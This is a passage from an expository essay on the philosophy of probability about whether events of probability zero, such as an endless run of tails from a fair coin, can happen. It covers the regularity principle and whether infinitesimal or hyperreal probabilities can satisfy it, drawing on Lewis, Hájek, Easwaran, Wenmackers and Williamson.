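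But whoever builds the model chooses its outcomes. We could leave out every sequence with finitely many heads. The remaining sequences still form a countably additive model of a fair coin, and every event that depends on only finitely many tosses keeps its probability, because we have removed only an event of probability zero. In this reduced model, the event of getting finitely many heads is the empty set. We can't tell from the probabilities which of the two models has the right outcomes.

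Philosophers also distinguish logical from metaphysical possibility. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and metaphysically possible if things really could have been that way. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang illustrates the difference with a person's parents. The idea that someone had different parents contains no contradiction, but arguably nobody could have had parents other than their own.

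In another sense, an event can happen if the physical set-up leaves it open. Some philosophers take this to require a chance greater than zero, but openness can also be described without numbers. In *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, Wenmackers (2024) does this with a tree of moments that has a single past and many futures, branching at every toss. A history is a complete path through the tree, and an event is really possible at a moment if it happens on some history that passes through that moment. Every endless history of tosses has standard probability zero, so real possibility in this sense doesn't require a positive probability.

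In the last sense, which concerns belief, something is possible for a person if their certainties leave it open. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) calls this doxastic possibility. Isaac Levi's notion of a "serious possibility" is similar. Wenmackers reports his example of a person who is certain that somebody will toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. Levi thought this person should still take seriously the possibility that the coin lands tails forever, even though that has probability zero. Serious possibilities differ from person to person. For example, someone who is certain, rightly or wrongly, that the share of heads will converge to one half has ruled out the coin landing heads only finitely many times.

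### Some sequence has to result

The main argument that null events can happen is short.

1. Somebody tosses a fair coin for ever.
2. The tosses produce some complete sequence.
3. Every complete sequence has probability zero.
4. So an event of probability zero happens.

If we weaken the first premise to "somebody could toss a fair coin for ever", the conclusion becomes that a null event could happen. The third premise needs only finite additivity, so the argument works without countable additivity. Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, make the same point about a perfectly sharp dart, which will hit some number between 0 and 1 even though each number has probability zero of being hit.

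We can leave any one null event out of the model, but not all of them, because every sequence belongs to a null event and no outcomes would remain.

The philosopher David Lewis rejected the third premise. In a postscript to *Causation*, Lewis (1986) discusses a fair spinner that stops at one exact angle, and says that people who give that angle probability zero are making a rounding error. He writes, "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens." He agreed with his opponents that the spinner can stop at that angle, but thought the chance was infinitesimal rather than zero.

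One objection to the second premise is that an endless series of tosses never finishes, so the record is always finite. Some interpreters take Aristotle to have held that claims about an undecided future are not yet true or false, and on such a view there may be no moment at which the coin has produced a complete sequence. But then the claim that the coin lands heads infinitely often would never come true either, nor would the claim that the frequency of heads converges to one half. The objection therefore gives no reason to think finitely many heads less possible than infinitely many.

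Lewis raised a different doubt about endless sequences. He thought that if nobody actually tosses a coin for ever, there is no particular sequence that it would have produced, only countless sequences that it might have produced, each with some chance, perhaps an infinitesimal one. This doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that the coin would have produced some sequence or other.

### Is endless tossing only a model?

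The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, insist that an infinite sequence of tosses is a mathematical model, not a physical event. Nature may contain no infinite sequences. Even a universe with infinitely many galaxies might not contain one, because in an infinite sequence of tosses each toss is followed by a next one, and a physical infinity need not have that structure.

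They add that the same physical situation can have several models. We can represent a vast number of tosses by an endless sequence or by a very long finite one. With a million tosses, each string of results has positive probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the only null event is the impossible one, so the puzzle about null events disappears. On this view, the exceptional sequences in the endless model are no evidence about what a physical coin can do. Kolmogorov's remark that such events are "merely ideal" fits this view.

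This is a good objection to anyone who argues from the model to physical possibility. A dart with a perfectly sharp tip doesn't answer it, since such a dart is equally idealized. Easwaran gives a more realistic example, which concerns belief and needs no endless process. Consider a physical constant such as the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Measurements leave a range of values open. For any n, we can divide the range into n intervals that a scientist finds about equally credible, so the scientist's credence in any exact value is at most about 1/n. If credences are real numbers, that credence must be zero. Yet the constant presumably has some exact value, and whichever it is, the scientist gave it credence zero. Space and time might be discrete in a way that leaves no exact value, but the scientist can't be certain of that.

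The same reply applies to the coin. As Easwaran says, to exclude endless sequences of tosses from a theory of credence, one would have to hold that no rational person can leave open the possibility of them. The fact that nobody ever tosses a coin for ever doesn't establish this. Scepticism about physical infinity doesn't either, because a person can doubt that endless tossing is possible without being certain that it is impossible.

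### From some sequence to finitely many heads

If a coin could be tossed for ever, the argument shows that some null event could happen, but not which one. A coin that could produce only sequences with infinitely many heads would satisfy all the argument's premises, since each of those sequences is also a null event. To conclude that the coin could land heads only finitely many times, we need a reason to think that at least one sequence with finitely many heads is possible.

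Easwaran argues from symmetry that nothing in the set-up favours some sequences over others, so there is no ground for treating some as possible and the rest as impossible. Heads and tails are symmetric on each toss, so reversing the results of some tosses in a possible sequence should give another possible sequence. Reversing every heads in a possible sequence gives all tails, so all tails should be possible too.

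But if the original sequence has infinitely many heads, this reverses infinitely many tosses at once. Finitely many reversals would still leave infinitely many heads. So the argument works only if the symmetry holds for infinitely many tosses together, which we can't learn by considering them a few at a time.

A more direct argument has the same gap. Its premise is that the coin could land tails on each toss, whatever came before, and its conclusion is that the coin could land tails on every toss from some point onward. The reduced model is a counterexample to this inference. Any finite record in it can be followed by any finite number of tails, but no sequence in it ends in tails for ever. Similarly, de Finetti's coin can produce a run of heads of any finite length, but never an endless one. The premise gives us, for every n, a possible sequence in which the next n tosses are tails, but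 the conclusion requires a single possible sequence that works for every n.

Independence doesn't fill the gap either. Probabilistic independence constrains only finite sets of tosses. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, distinguishes it from a causal kind of independence, in which the chance of heads on the next toss would be the same however the earlier tosses had gone. But each toss has only finitely many predecessors, so the chance of heads could be 1/2 after every finite sequence of tosses even if the coin were somehow bound to land heads infinitely often.

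One way to fill the gap is to assume closure, the principle that a sequence is possible if all its finite beginnings are. Closure usually holds in branching-time theories, because every unbroken path through the tree counts as a history. After any finite run of tails, the coin can land tails again, so the path of endless tails is a history. Logicians have also studied "bundled" trees, in which only some of the paths count as histories.

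The principle of free recombination would also suffice. According to this principle, if each toss has two possible results and no toss constrains another, then every sequence of results is possible, including an infinite sequence of tails.

Free recombination is hard to reject for a coin. Someone who rejects it must accept a restriction on the whole infinite sequence of tosses that doesn't restrict any finite number of them, and it is hard to see what could enforce that. Tails is possible on every toss, however many tails came before it. So if endless tossing is possible, there is a strong case that endless tails is possible too. But this case rests on a view about how possibilities combine, which the probabilities neither support nor undermine.

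### The case for regularity

Lewis's claim that nothing with zero chance ever happens is a version of regularity, the principle that only impossible events have probability zero. In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek expresses the idea as "If it can happen, then it has a chance of happening". Regularity requires anyone who thinks endless tails possible to give it a positive probability, but doesn't rule out that possibility.

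The principle has a version for each sense of "possible". Tang finds that Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility, Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, and Robert Stalnaker meant epistemic possibility, or consistency with what a person knows. Some versions are too strong as constraints on credences. "Clinton is the number 17" contains no logical contradiction, as Hájek notes, but we may be certain it is false. It is metaphysically possible that no thinking thing exists, but a thinker can rule that out.

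Learning also causes trouble. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, observes that people who update on evidence in the standard way become certain of it, even though it could have been false. Lewis's version avoids this because it governs only a person's credences before any evidence arrives. Hájek thinks the most plausible version concerns doxastic possibility, or what a person's beliefs leave open, though he rejects that version too. It requires a person who leaves every endless sequence open to have a positive credence in each.

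Mancosu and Massas prove that a probability is regular exactly when removing any outcomes from an event always lowers its probability. If A is a proper subset of B, then P(B) is P(A) plus the probability of the outcomes in B but not in A, which regularity makes positive. So "at least one head", which excludes only the sequence of all tails, must have a probability below one. Hájek lists as an attraction of regularity that theorems such as the strong law would no longer need the qualification "with probability one". But in some sequences of coin tosses the share of heads does not converge to one half, so a regular probability would have to assign the law a probability slightly below one, and the qualification would be false rather than redundant.

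**Betting.** De Finetti's coherence forbids prices that guarantee a loss. In 1955 Shimony and Kemeny proposed a stronger requirement, later called strict coherence, which also forbids sets of bets that might lose money and can't make any. Someone with credence zero that the coin will land heads only finitely often should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays £1 if it does. Giving the ticket away might cost them £1 and can't earn them anything. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book" argument, because the loss is possible but not certain. *Strict coherence on many-valued events* (Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, 2018) extends the link between strict coherence and regularity to logics in which a claim can be partly true.

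Easwaran answers as he does in the betting argument for countable additivity, by saying that people are only required to accept strictly favourable bets. Someone with credence zero should sell the ticket for a penny but needn't give it away. Keeping the ticket and giving it away have the same expected value, but giving it away could lose them money and couldn't gain them any, which can break the tie.

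If the credence in finitely many heads were infinitesimal, the ticket would have no exactly fair price. Prices are real numbers, so selling the ticket at any positive price would be favourable, and so would accepting it for nothing. A supporter of regularity who insists that every bet must have an exactly fair price therefore can't make this credence infinitesimal.

Hájek accepts that such ties are a problem for decision theory. Suppose somebody offers you a free ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on 1/2. By the usual calculation the ticket is worth nothing, yet it can't leave you worse off and might make you rich. Hájek prefers the ticket to nothing and concludes that expected utility theory needs revising. He doesn't think regularity solves the problem, and argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that it conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

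**Stubbornness.** Lewis also argued that a person who starts with credence zero in a possible claim can never learn that it is true. Suppose their credence in A is zero and they learn B, which had a positive credence. Their new credence in A is

P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B) = 0,

because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Repeating the process changes nothing. Such a person, Lewis wrote, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

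For a coin that is certainly fair, this refusal looks reasonable. A billion tails in a row leave the credence in finitely many heads at zero, as they should, because the first billion tosses carry no information about later ones. A sensible observer should doubt that the coin is fair, and this doesn't require regularity. Suppose they start with a credence of one in a million that both sides are tails, and otherwise think the coin fair. After 30 tails in a row, the odds are about 1,074 to 1 that the coin has two tails, so their credence in finitely many heads is over 99.9%. They have learned from the tosses even though they still give most single sequences credence zero.

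Easwaran replies to the general argument with a dilemma. If people can sometimes learn a claim to which they gave credence zero, they need a way to update that doesn't divide by zero, and the available methods let them become confident in A. If nobody can ever learn such a claim, then no possible evidence supports A strongly enough, and it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving it.

Infinitesimal credences don't help, either. Suppose A has an infinitesimal credence, and take any evidence B with an ordinary positive credence. "A and B" is at most as probable as A, so dividing its credence by the credence in B gives an infinitesimal or zero. After learning B, the believer's credence in A is therefore still below every positive real number. Easwaran reports that Timothy Williamson uses stubbornness as an argument against the Bayesian picture of belief, not as an argument for regularity.

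Easwaran suspects that the real motive for regularity is simpler. Zero is the lowest possible credence, and if endless tails and a contradiction both get zero, the numbers represent a person as equally confident in both, although only endless tails could happen.

He replies that the numbers needn't represent everything about a person's state of belief, which also includes which outcomes they leave open and how probable they think things are on various suppositions. We could count one event as more likely than another if its probability is greater or if it properly contains the other. Endless tails is then more likely than a contradiction, because the set containing that sequence properly contains the empty set. Alternatively, we could suppose that one of the two events happens and compare their probabilities on that supposition, which also makes endless tails more likely.

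Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, objects that both rules miss some comparisons. His example uses intervals, but the objection also applies to coin tosses, where both rules miss the comparison between "the first toss is heads" and "the first toss is tails, but some later toss is heads".

1. "The first toss is heads" is as likely as "the first toss is tails".
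2. "The first toss is tails, but some later toss is heads" is "the first toss is tails" without the sequence of all tails. If every possible sequence adds something, it is less likely than "the first toss is tails".
3. So it is also less likely than "the first toss is heads".

Neither of Easwaran's rules gives this result. Both events have probability 1/2, neither contains the other, and they are still equally probable given that one of them happens. Thong suggests using the rules only to show that one event is more likely than another, without assuming that they detect every difference. Used this way, the rules would still rank endless tails as more likely than a contradiction.

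Easwaran could also question the reasoning, because he doubts that intuition can tell whether two events are equally probable or whether it's only true that neither is more probable than the other. If "heads first" and "tails first" aren't equally probable but neither is more probable, then making one slightly less probable needn't make it less probable than the other. Williamson rejects the requirement that led to the difficulty. According to Thong, he denies that a possible event always deserves more confidence than an impossible one, and his coin argument aims to show that an endless run of heads has probability exactly zero.

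### Why real numbers can't satisfy regularity

Whatever the merits of these arguments, no real-valued probability can be regular over all endless sequences of tosses. Hájek states the theorem for any uncountable set of outcomes. For coin tossing, the proof starts from the fact that, for each positive whole number n, at most n mutually exclusive events can have a probability of 1/n or more. Only countably many such events can therefore have positive probability, so the sequences with positive probability fit on one list. No list contains every endless sequence, so some sequences don't have positive probability.

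In fact, uncountably many don't. If we could list the leftover sequences as well, we could alternate between the two lists and so list every sequence.

The proof uses only finite additivity. It doesn't assume that the coin is fair or the tosses independent, so the problem doesn't come from treating all sequences alike. Someone might give half their credence to a fair coin and spread the other half over the sequences with finitely many heads, giving 1/4 to the first on a list, 1/8 to the next, and so on. Each of those sequences then has positive credence, but this person is no longer certain the coin is fair, and every sequence with infinitely many heads still has credence zero.

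Hájek points out that regularity can also fail because a possible event has no probability at all. The set of representatives is an example. It contains sequences, so it is a possible event, but the fair-coin measure doesn't assign it a probability.

A supporter of regularity therefore has to rule out most of the infinite sequences or use numbers other than the reals. Lewis anticipated the objection that there are too many possible worlds for every possibility to have a positive credence. He replied that this is true only if credences must be real numbers, and he allowed infinitesimal credences.

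## Can infinitesimals give every possible sequence a positive probability?

Lewis could allow infinitesimal credences because the logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers while keeping the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The numbers in such an enlarged system are called hyperreal numbers. We can use them to give every infinite sequence of coin tosses a positive probability. But this doesn't determine the probability of getting only finitely many heads, which can still be infinitesimal, almost one, or anything in between.

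### Hyperreal numbers

Easwaran explains why hyperreal numbers exist. The argument starts with all the true first-order statements about the real numbers, which generalize about numbers but not about sets of numbers. It then introduces a new name, c, and adds the statement that c is greater than zero and, for each positive real number, the statement that c is smaller than that number. Any finite selection from this collection mentions only finitely many real numbers, so we can satisfy it by letting c be a positive real number smaller than all the positive ones mentioned. By the compactness theorem of logic, some number system then satisfies the whole collection, and in that system c is an infinitesimal.

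The transfer principle says that every first-order truth about the real numbers also holds in the new system. For example, every real number except zero has a reciprocal, so c has one too, and 1/c is greater than every ordinary whole number. There is a whole number between x and x + 1 for every x, so there are infinitely large whole numbers near 1/c. The numbers 2c and c² are also infinitesimals, and c² is infinitely smaller than c. Any hyperreal number that isn't infinite is infinitely close to exactly one real number, so we can round it to that number, as when 3 + c rounds to 3.

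Statements about all sets of numbers may fail to transfer. For example, every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals has upper bounds and no least one. No infinitesimal is an upper bound, because doubling a positive infinitesimal gives a larger one, and half of any upper bound is a smaller upper bound. Transfer works only for internal sets, which are roughly the sets we can define in ordinary mathematical terms from particular hyperreal numbers. The whole numbers up to 1/c form an internal set. Other sets, including the set of infinitesimals, are external.

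### A coin tossed an infinite whole number of times

Let M be an infinite whole number, and toss a fair coin M times. By transfer, we can calculate as if M were finite. There are 2ᴹ possible records, each with probability 1/2ᴹ, so "all heads" has a positive infinitesimal probability. "Exactly one head" has probability M/2ᴹ, which is infinitely larger but still infinitesimal. The probability of at most k heads is

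[1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 + … + M(M − 1)…(M − k + 1)/k!]/2ᴹ.

This is infinitesimal for every ordinary whole number k. The bracket counts the ways to choose at most k of the M tosses. There are at most (M + 1)ᵏ such choices, because we can make each one by filling k slots, each with a toss or a blank. For ordinary n, the ratio (n + 1)ᵏ/2ⁿ tends to zero, so for any positive real number r, the ratio is below r from some n onward. By transfer, the ratio is also below r at M, because M is larger than every ordinary n.

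The event "finitely many heads" is external in this model. If it were internal, the set of head counts it allows, which is the set of all ordinary whole numbers, would be internal too. By transfer, every nonempty internal set of whole numbers with an upper bound has a greatest member. The ordinary whole numbers have M as an upper bound but no greatest member, so they form an external set. Because the event is external, we can't find its probability by counting records.

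No number in the system could be the probability of "finitely many heads". Let pₖ be the probability of at most k heads, and suppose that "finitely many heads" had probability x. Then x would be at least pₖ for every finite k and at most pₖ for every infinite k. The set of all k for which pₖ is at most x is internal and contains every finite k, so it must also contain some infinite K. Then x is at least the probability of at most K heads. But K − 1 is also infinite, so x is at most the probability of at most K − 1 heads. This is a contradiction, because the probability of at most K − 1 heads is less than the probability of at most K heads.

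Easwaran uses a similar argument for the event that every toss with an ordinary number lands heads. Every positive real number is too large to be its probability, and every infinitesimal is too small, because there is an infinite whole number N for which 1/2ᴺ is larger than that infinitesimal, and N heads in a row guarantee heads on all those tosses. So the model gives a probability to M heads in a row, but not to the endless run of heads in the original puzzle.

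We can recover real-valued probabilities with a method Peter Loeb published in 1975. First, we round the probability of every internal event to the nearest real number. Then we give an external event a probability if, for every positive real number δ, there is an internal event inside it and another containing it whose probabilities differ by less than δ. Loeb proved that the resulting probabilities are countably additive in the hyperreal systems mathematicians normally use.

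The probability of getting only finitely many heads in M tosses is then zero. The share of heads would have to be below 1/4, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most 2e^(−M/8), an infinitesimal. The probability is also zero if we count only the tosses with ordinary numbers, which form an ordinary endless sequence. The runs of tails used with Dubins and Savage's rule, continued up to toss M, form an internal event that includes every case with finitely many heads among these tosses, and we can make the internal event's probability as small as we like. For these tosses, Loeb's method gives exactly the standard probability, without infinitesimals.

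### Infinitesimals for ordinary endless sequences

Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers wanted infinitesimal probabilities for sets of ordinary endless sequences. Their theory, which they present in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, gives a probability to every set of outcomes. The probabilities belong to a number system that extends the real numbers, and they must meet four requirements:

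- No probability is negative.
- The certain event has probability one, and no other event does.
- The probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up.
- Given any nonempty finite set of outcomes, all conditional probabilities are real numbers, and a generalized limit of these conditional probabilities gives the probability of each event.

These requirements imply regularity. If an event has probability zero, its complement has probability one and is therefore certain, so the event is impossible.

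The requirement about limits resembles a condition in the standard theory. Suppose that each of the events Ω₁, Ω₂, Ω₃, … contains the one before it, and that together they include every outcome. Given finite additivity, continuity is equivalent to P(A given Ωₙ) converging to P(A) for every event A and every such sequence. Benci and his co-authors replace the growing sequence of events with finite sets of outcomes.

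For a fair coin, every sequence has the same weight, so the probability of A given a finite set λ of sequences is the share of λ's members that belong to A. P(A) is the generalized limit of this share as λ grows to take in every sequence. The generalized limit always exists, even when an ordinary limit does not. It depends on an ultrafilter like the one used for the infinite lottery in which every set has probability 0 or 1, except that this one determines which collections of finite sets count as large. For each sequence, the finite sets that contain it must form a large collection. The theory's numbers are the generalized limits of quantities that vary with λ. Two such quantities have the same limit if they agree on a large collection, and one has a greater limit than the other if it is greater on a large collection.

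A single sequence makes up 1/|λ| of any λ that contains it, where |λ| is the number of members of λ. For every ordinary positive integer n, the sets with more than n members form a large collection, so the limit of 1/|λ| is below 1/n but still positive. We call this infinitesimal limit ε. Every sequence has probability ε, and a set of k sequences has probability kε.

Events that depend on only finitely many tosses should keep their usual probabilities, so the coin model uses only finite sets of a special kind. We build each set by choosing a whole number n and a finite set σ of endless sequences, then putting each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n results in front of each member of σ. If n is at least 3, exactly one-eighth of the sequences in the set begin with HHT. We let n pass every ordinary whole number as the sets grow, so the probability that a sequence begins with HHT is exactly 1/8.

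The theory also gives a probability to the set of representatives, which has no standard probability. Once n is large enough, swapping heads and tails at finitely many tosses only rearranges the members of the special finite sets. The set of representatives and its infinitely many copies therefore all have the same probability, which must be a positive infinitesimal.

This theory replaces countable additivity with a different rule. An event can be divided into any number of mutually exclusive parts, even uncountably many. For each finite set λ, only finitely many parts contain members of λ, so we can add the parts' shares of λ in the ordinary way. The probability of the whole event is the generalized limit of these sums. In this sense, the probabilities of all the single sequences add up to one.

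### What probability does finitely many heads get?

In the coin model, adding n results to the start of a sequence doesn't change whether it has finitely many heads. So sequences with finitely many heads make up the same share of each special finite set as they do of σ, which can be any finite set of infinite sequences.

We can add sequences with finitely many heads to σ until they make up 99% of it, or 99.9%, or more. We can also add enough sequences with infinitely many heads to make that share as small as we like. In either case, σ can still include any sequences we want. So one choice of ultrafilter makes the probability of finitely many heads infinitely close to one, another makes it infinitesimal, and others make it infinitely close to any real number in between. In all these versions, HHT has probability 1/8 and all single sequences are equally probable.

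The difference doesn't show up in the probabilities of the event's parts. Whichever ultrafilter we choose, the probability of no heads is ε, and the probabilities that the last head comes at toss 1, 2, 3 and so on are ε, 2ε, 4ε, ….

*Non-Archimedean Probability* claims, and Wenmackers repeats, that if the probabilities are correct for every finite number of tosses, they must agree with the standard probability, up to an infinitesimal, wherever a standard probability exists. The event that the coin lands heads only finitely many times is a counterexample, because rounding the probabilities to real numbers guarantees only finite additivity, which also allows de Finetti's coin.

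We can guarantee agreement by choosing the finite sets more carefully. In *Elementary numerosity and measures*, Benci, Bottazzi and Di Nasso (2012) start with any finitely additive probability that gives each outcome zero, and construct an infinitesimal probability that rounds to it. For any finite list of sequences and events, they find a finite set that contains those sequences and in which each event's share is as close as we like to its given probability. They can also give finite-horizon events with equal probabilities exactly equal shares, so HHT still gets exactly 1/8.

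This method makes the probability of finitely many heads infinitesimal if we start from the standard probability, and infinitely close to one if we start from de Finetti's coin. *Some applications of numerosities in measure theory* (2014) proposes a model of this type as a version of Laplace's idea that probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. Its theorem about coin tossing establishes that a suitable way of counting exists, but not that it is the only one. So infinitesimals don't help us decide whether to accept countable additivity, because finitely many heads is infinitely improbable only if we build that into the model.

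### Remote possibility

Wenmackers uses infinitesimal probabilities to distinguish two grades of possibility. A claim is appreciably possible if its probability is positive and not infinitesimal, and remotely possible if its probability is a positive infinitesimal. The probabilities are conditional on what has happened so far, so a claim's status can change over time.

| Claim | Tosses so far | Probability | Status |
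|---|---|---|---|
| Every toss is heads | none | ε | remotely possible |
| Every toss is heads | HHHH | 16ε | remotely possible |
| Every toss is heads | HHT | 0 | impossible |
| Some toss is tails | none | 1 − ε | appreciably possible, but not certain |

The same grades apply to what might have been. Suppose that the first four tosses were HHTH. To judge whether every toss could have been heads if the third had been, Wenmackers goes back to the moment after the second toss and supposes that the third is heads. That every toss is heads is then a remote possibility, with probability 8ε, or 16ε if we also keep the actual result of the fourth toss.

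Wenmackers compares this with proposals that let people ignore small enough probabilities when they make decisions. These proposals need a threshold, and any choice of threshold can seem arbitrary. Infinitesimal probabilities are below every positive real threshold, so anyone who ignores some outcomes because they are improbable can ignore these too. Wenmackers still wants a theory to distinguish outcomes with infinitesimal probability from impossible ones.

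For events with a standard probability, we don't need infinitesimals to distinguish remote possibilities from impossible events. Wenmackers acknowledges that we can identify the same remote possibilities by checking that an event has a standard probability of zero and contains at least one sequence. This assumes that the infinitesimal probability rounds to the standard one.

She also suggests that, for a fair coin, an event is remotely possible if it contains countably many sequences and appreciably possible if it contains uncountably many. Neither claim holds in general. The event "only finitely many tosses are heads" contains countably many sequences, but it is appreciably possible in the model based on de Finetti's coin. The null event "every odd-numbered toss is tails" is only remotely possible, although it contains uncountably many sequences.

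### Are there enough numbers?

Real numbers can't give every sequence a positive probability because there are too many sequences. Hájek foresees an "arms race" in which supporters of regularity introduce more numbers and opponents respond with larger sets of outcomes. In 2013 Alexander Pruss proved that opponents can always respond to a number system fixed in advance. If there are more outcomes than numbers in the system, no regular probability can assign a value to every set of outcomes.

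Mancosu and Massas strengthen this result by showing that regularity fails even when there are only as many outcomes as numbers. Suppose regularity holds, and label each outcome with a different number so that every number is used. We start with the impossible event, which has probability 0, and add the outcome labelled 0. The new event has a higher probability, so we add the outcome labelled with that probability, and so on. After an infinite run of additions, we combine all the outcomes added so far into one event and continue. By regularity, each event is more probable than all the earlier ones, so its probability is a new number and there is always another outcome to add. The process could therefore go on for more steps than there are outcomes, which is impossible because each step adds a new outcome.

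There are as many sequences of tosses as there are real numbers. The simplest hyperreal systems, built from infinite lists of real numbers, are no larger, so they can't supply a regular probability for every set of sequences. The systems that Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers construct are large enough. Mancosu and Massas show, assuming the generalized continuum hypothesis (a standard assumption about infinite sizes), that a suitable hyperreal system of a given size exists exactly when that size is greater than the number of outcomes.

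Hofweber argues in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* that Pruss's theorem is a problem only if we must measure all probabilities with the same numbers. He thinks we should choose a number system to suit the events, just as we choose numbers to suit the collections we count. The whole numbers work for counting finite collections even though they can't count the collection of all whole numbers. Hájek objects that a theory with such a flexible range of values would look very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber answers that we can keep the axioms, with finite additivity, and replace "a real number" with "a member of a suitable hyperreal system". For coin tossing, the set of outcomes is fixed and large enough systems exist, so Pruss's theorem doesn't rule out regularity.

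We need far fewer numbers if we don't insist on a probability for every set. Mancosu and Massas consider the case where the only events are finite sets of outcomes and their complements. We can then give a set of k outcomes probability kε and give its complement probability 1 − kε, using only countably many numbers. These events don't include "the first toss is heads", but we can adapt the idea to include it.

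Adding or removing finitely many sequences turns a finite-horizon event into a new event. The new event's probability is the original event's usual probability, plus ε for every sequence added and minus ε for every one removed. For example, "at least one head" has probability 1 − ε, and "the first toss is heads or every toss is tails" has probability 1/2 + ε. Two different finite-horizon events differ by infinitely many sequences, so this rule gives each event only one probability. The resulting probability function is finitely additive and regular.

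All its values have the form a + bε, where a is an ordinary fraction and b is a whole number, possibly negative. To compare two values, we compare a first, and compare b only if the values of a are equal. The construction requires neither an ultrafilter nor the axiom of choice. It gives each sequence a positive probability, but it doesn't cover the event "finitely many heads", which differs from every finite-horizon event by infinitely many sequences.

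### Which infinitesimal?

In 2004 Adam Elga argued that infinitesimals don't solve a problem for Lewis's account of the laws of nature. According to Lewis, the laws belong to the system that best combines simplicity, strength and fit, and a system fits well if it gives the actual history of the world a high chance. But many serious physical theories give every complete history a chance of zero, so we can't compare their fit. Replacing the zeros with infinitesimals doesn't help, because many different infinitesimal probabilities round to the same real-valued probability, and the choice among them can change which theory fits best.

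Such choices affect simple cases too. For a lottery over the positive whole numbers, *Non-Archimedean Probability* takes limits over the sets {1, 2, …, n}. If we use only even values of n, the probability of drawing an even number is exactly 1/2. If we use only odd values, it is 1/2 minus half the probability of any single ticket.

Pruss makes a similar criticism with a general method for changing infinitesimal probabilities. The method splits each probability into the nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder, then doubles the remainder. For example, 1/2 + ε becomes 1/2 + 2ε, and ε becomes 2ε. The new probability function is still finitely additive and regular, and it leads to the same choices as the original between gambles with finitely many real-valued payoffs. Pruss concludes that infinitesimal probabilities contain more information than any plausible constraints determine.

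Bottazzi and Katz reply that the rescaled probabilities are external, so the transfer principle doesn't apply to them. For example, when the coin is tossed M times, doubling the remainders gives each of the 2ᴹ records a probability of 2/2ᴹ, so the probabilities of the records add up to 2, although the certain event still has probability one. Requiring internal probabilities excludes this rescaling, but we could still toss the coin M + 1 times instead, which halves the probability of all heads.

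Bottazzi and Katz also deny that underdetermination is a special problem for infinitesimals. They argue that the usual assumptions about a fair spinner, Lewis's example, do not even together determine a unique model, whether its probabilities are real or hyperreal. This is a reasonable reply if we want a probability for every set, since a real-valued probability can also be extended to all sets in different ways. But fairness, independence and countable additivity do determine the real-valued probability of every event in the usual class of coin-tossing events, whereas infinitesimal models need a further choice even for "all heads".

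### Could a person have a hyperreal credence?

Easwaran argues from four premises that hyperreal numbers are too complex to be anybody's credences in ordinary claims, by which he means claims that don't mention hyperreal numbers.

1. A complete physical description of the world determines each person's credence in each claim.
2. The rule that connects the physical facts to credences isn't so complex that the usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, leave open whether it exists.
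3. Real numbers are enough to describe all physical quantities.
4. Without the axiom of choice, set theory leaves open whether any rule leads from real numbers to hyperreal ones.

A coin-tossing example shows why the fourth premise is plausible. Suppose we have an infinite whole number M. Transfer extends every endless sequence of tosses to infinite positions, so each sequence has a result at position M. Let B be the set of sequences with heads there. Changing finitely many ordinary tosses never affects whether a sequence belongs to B, and Kolmogorov proved that such an event has standard probability 0 or 1, if it has one. But swapping heads and tails on every toss turns B into its complement, so by symmetry its probability would be 1/2. B therefore has no standard probability. In Solovay's version of set theory, every set of sequences has a standard probability, so no such M can exist.

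A defender of hyperreal credences could reject the third premise by arguing that if voltages in the brain could take hyperreal values, perhaps credences could too. Easwaran replies that physics, not an appeal to regularity, should decide whether voltages can take such values. He also considers the objection that theories of credence describe ideal believers, not real people. He answers that idealizing believers as perfectly logical removes a human limitation, whereas giving them hyperreal credences would add a structure that nothing physical has.

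Infinitesimals have a practical advantage for conditional probabilities. If we learn that the coin produced one of two particular sequences, each should have probability 1/2. Infinitesimals let us calculate this by dividing ε by 2ε, whereas with real-valued probabilities the same formula gives 0/0. But we can also get 1/2 by treating real-valued conditional probabilities as basic, as Karl Popper proposed. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that rounding the conditional probabilities of a regular hyperreal probability to the nearest real numbers always gives a system of Popper's kind, and that we can get every such system this way. Easwaran points out that many different hyperreal probabilities lead to the same system, and he thinks the differences between them don't reflect anything in a person's beliefs.

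His complexity argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreal numbers. It doesn't exclude the values a + bε, since each is a pair of ordinary numbers. Easwaran discusses a related approach, lexicographic probability, which uses a sequence of ordinary probability functions and updates with a later one when the earlier ones give the new evidence probability zero. He regards it as "a relatively empty terminological question" whether such systems contain new numbers or only ordinary probabilities with extra structure.

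## Must an endless run of heads have probability exactly zero?

In the infinitesimal model of a fair coin, "every toss is heads" has probability ε. "Every toss after the first is heads" has probability 2ε, because the first toss can land either way. Williamson (2007) argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* that these two probabilities should be equal. If they are, both must be exactly zero, and regularity fails even with infinitesimals.

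### The halving argument

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and the tosses are independent. Let H₁ be the event that every toss is heads, and H₂ the event that every toss after the first is heads.

1. H₁ happens exactly when the first toss is heads and H₂ happens.
2. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, whatever the later tosses do, so P(H₁) = P(H₂)/2.
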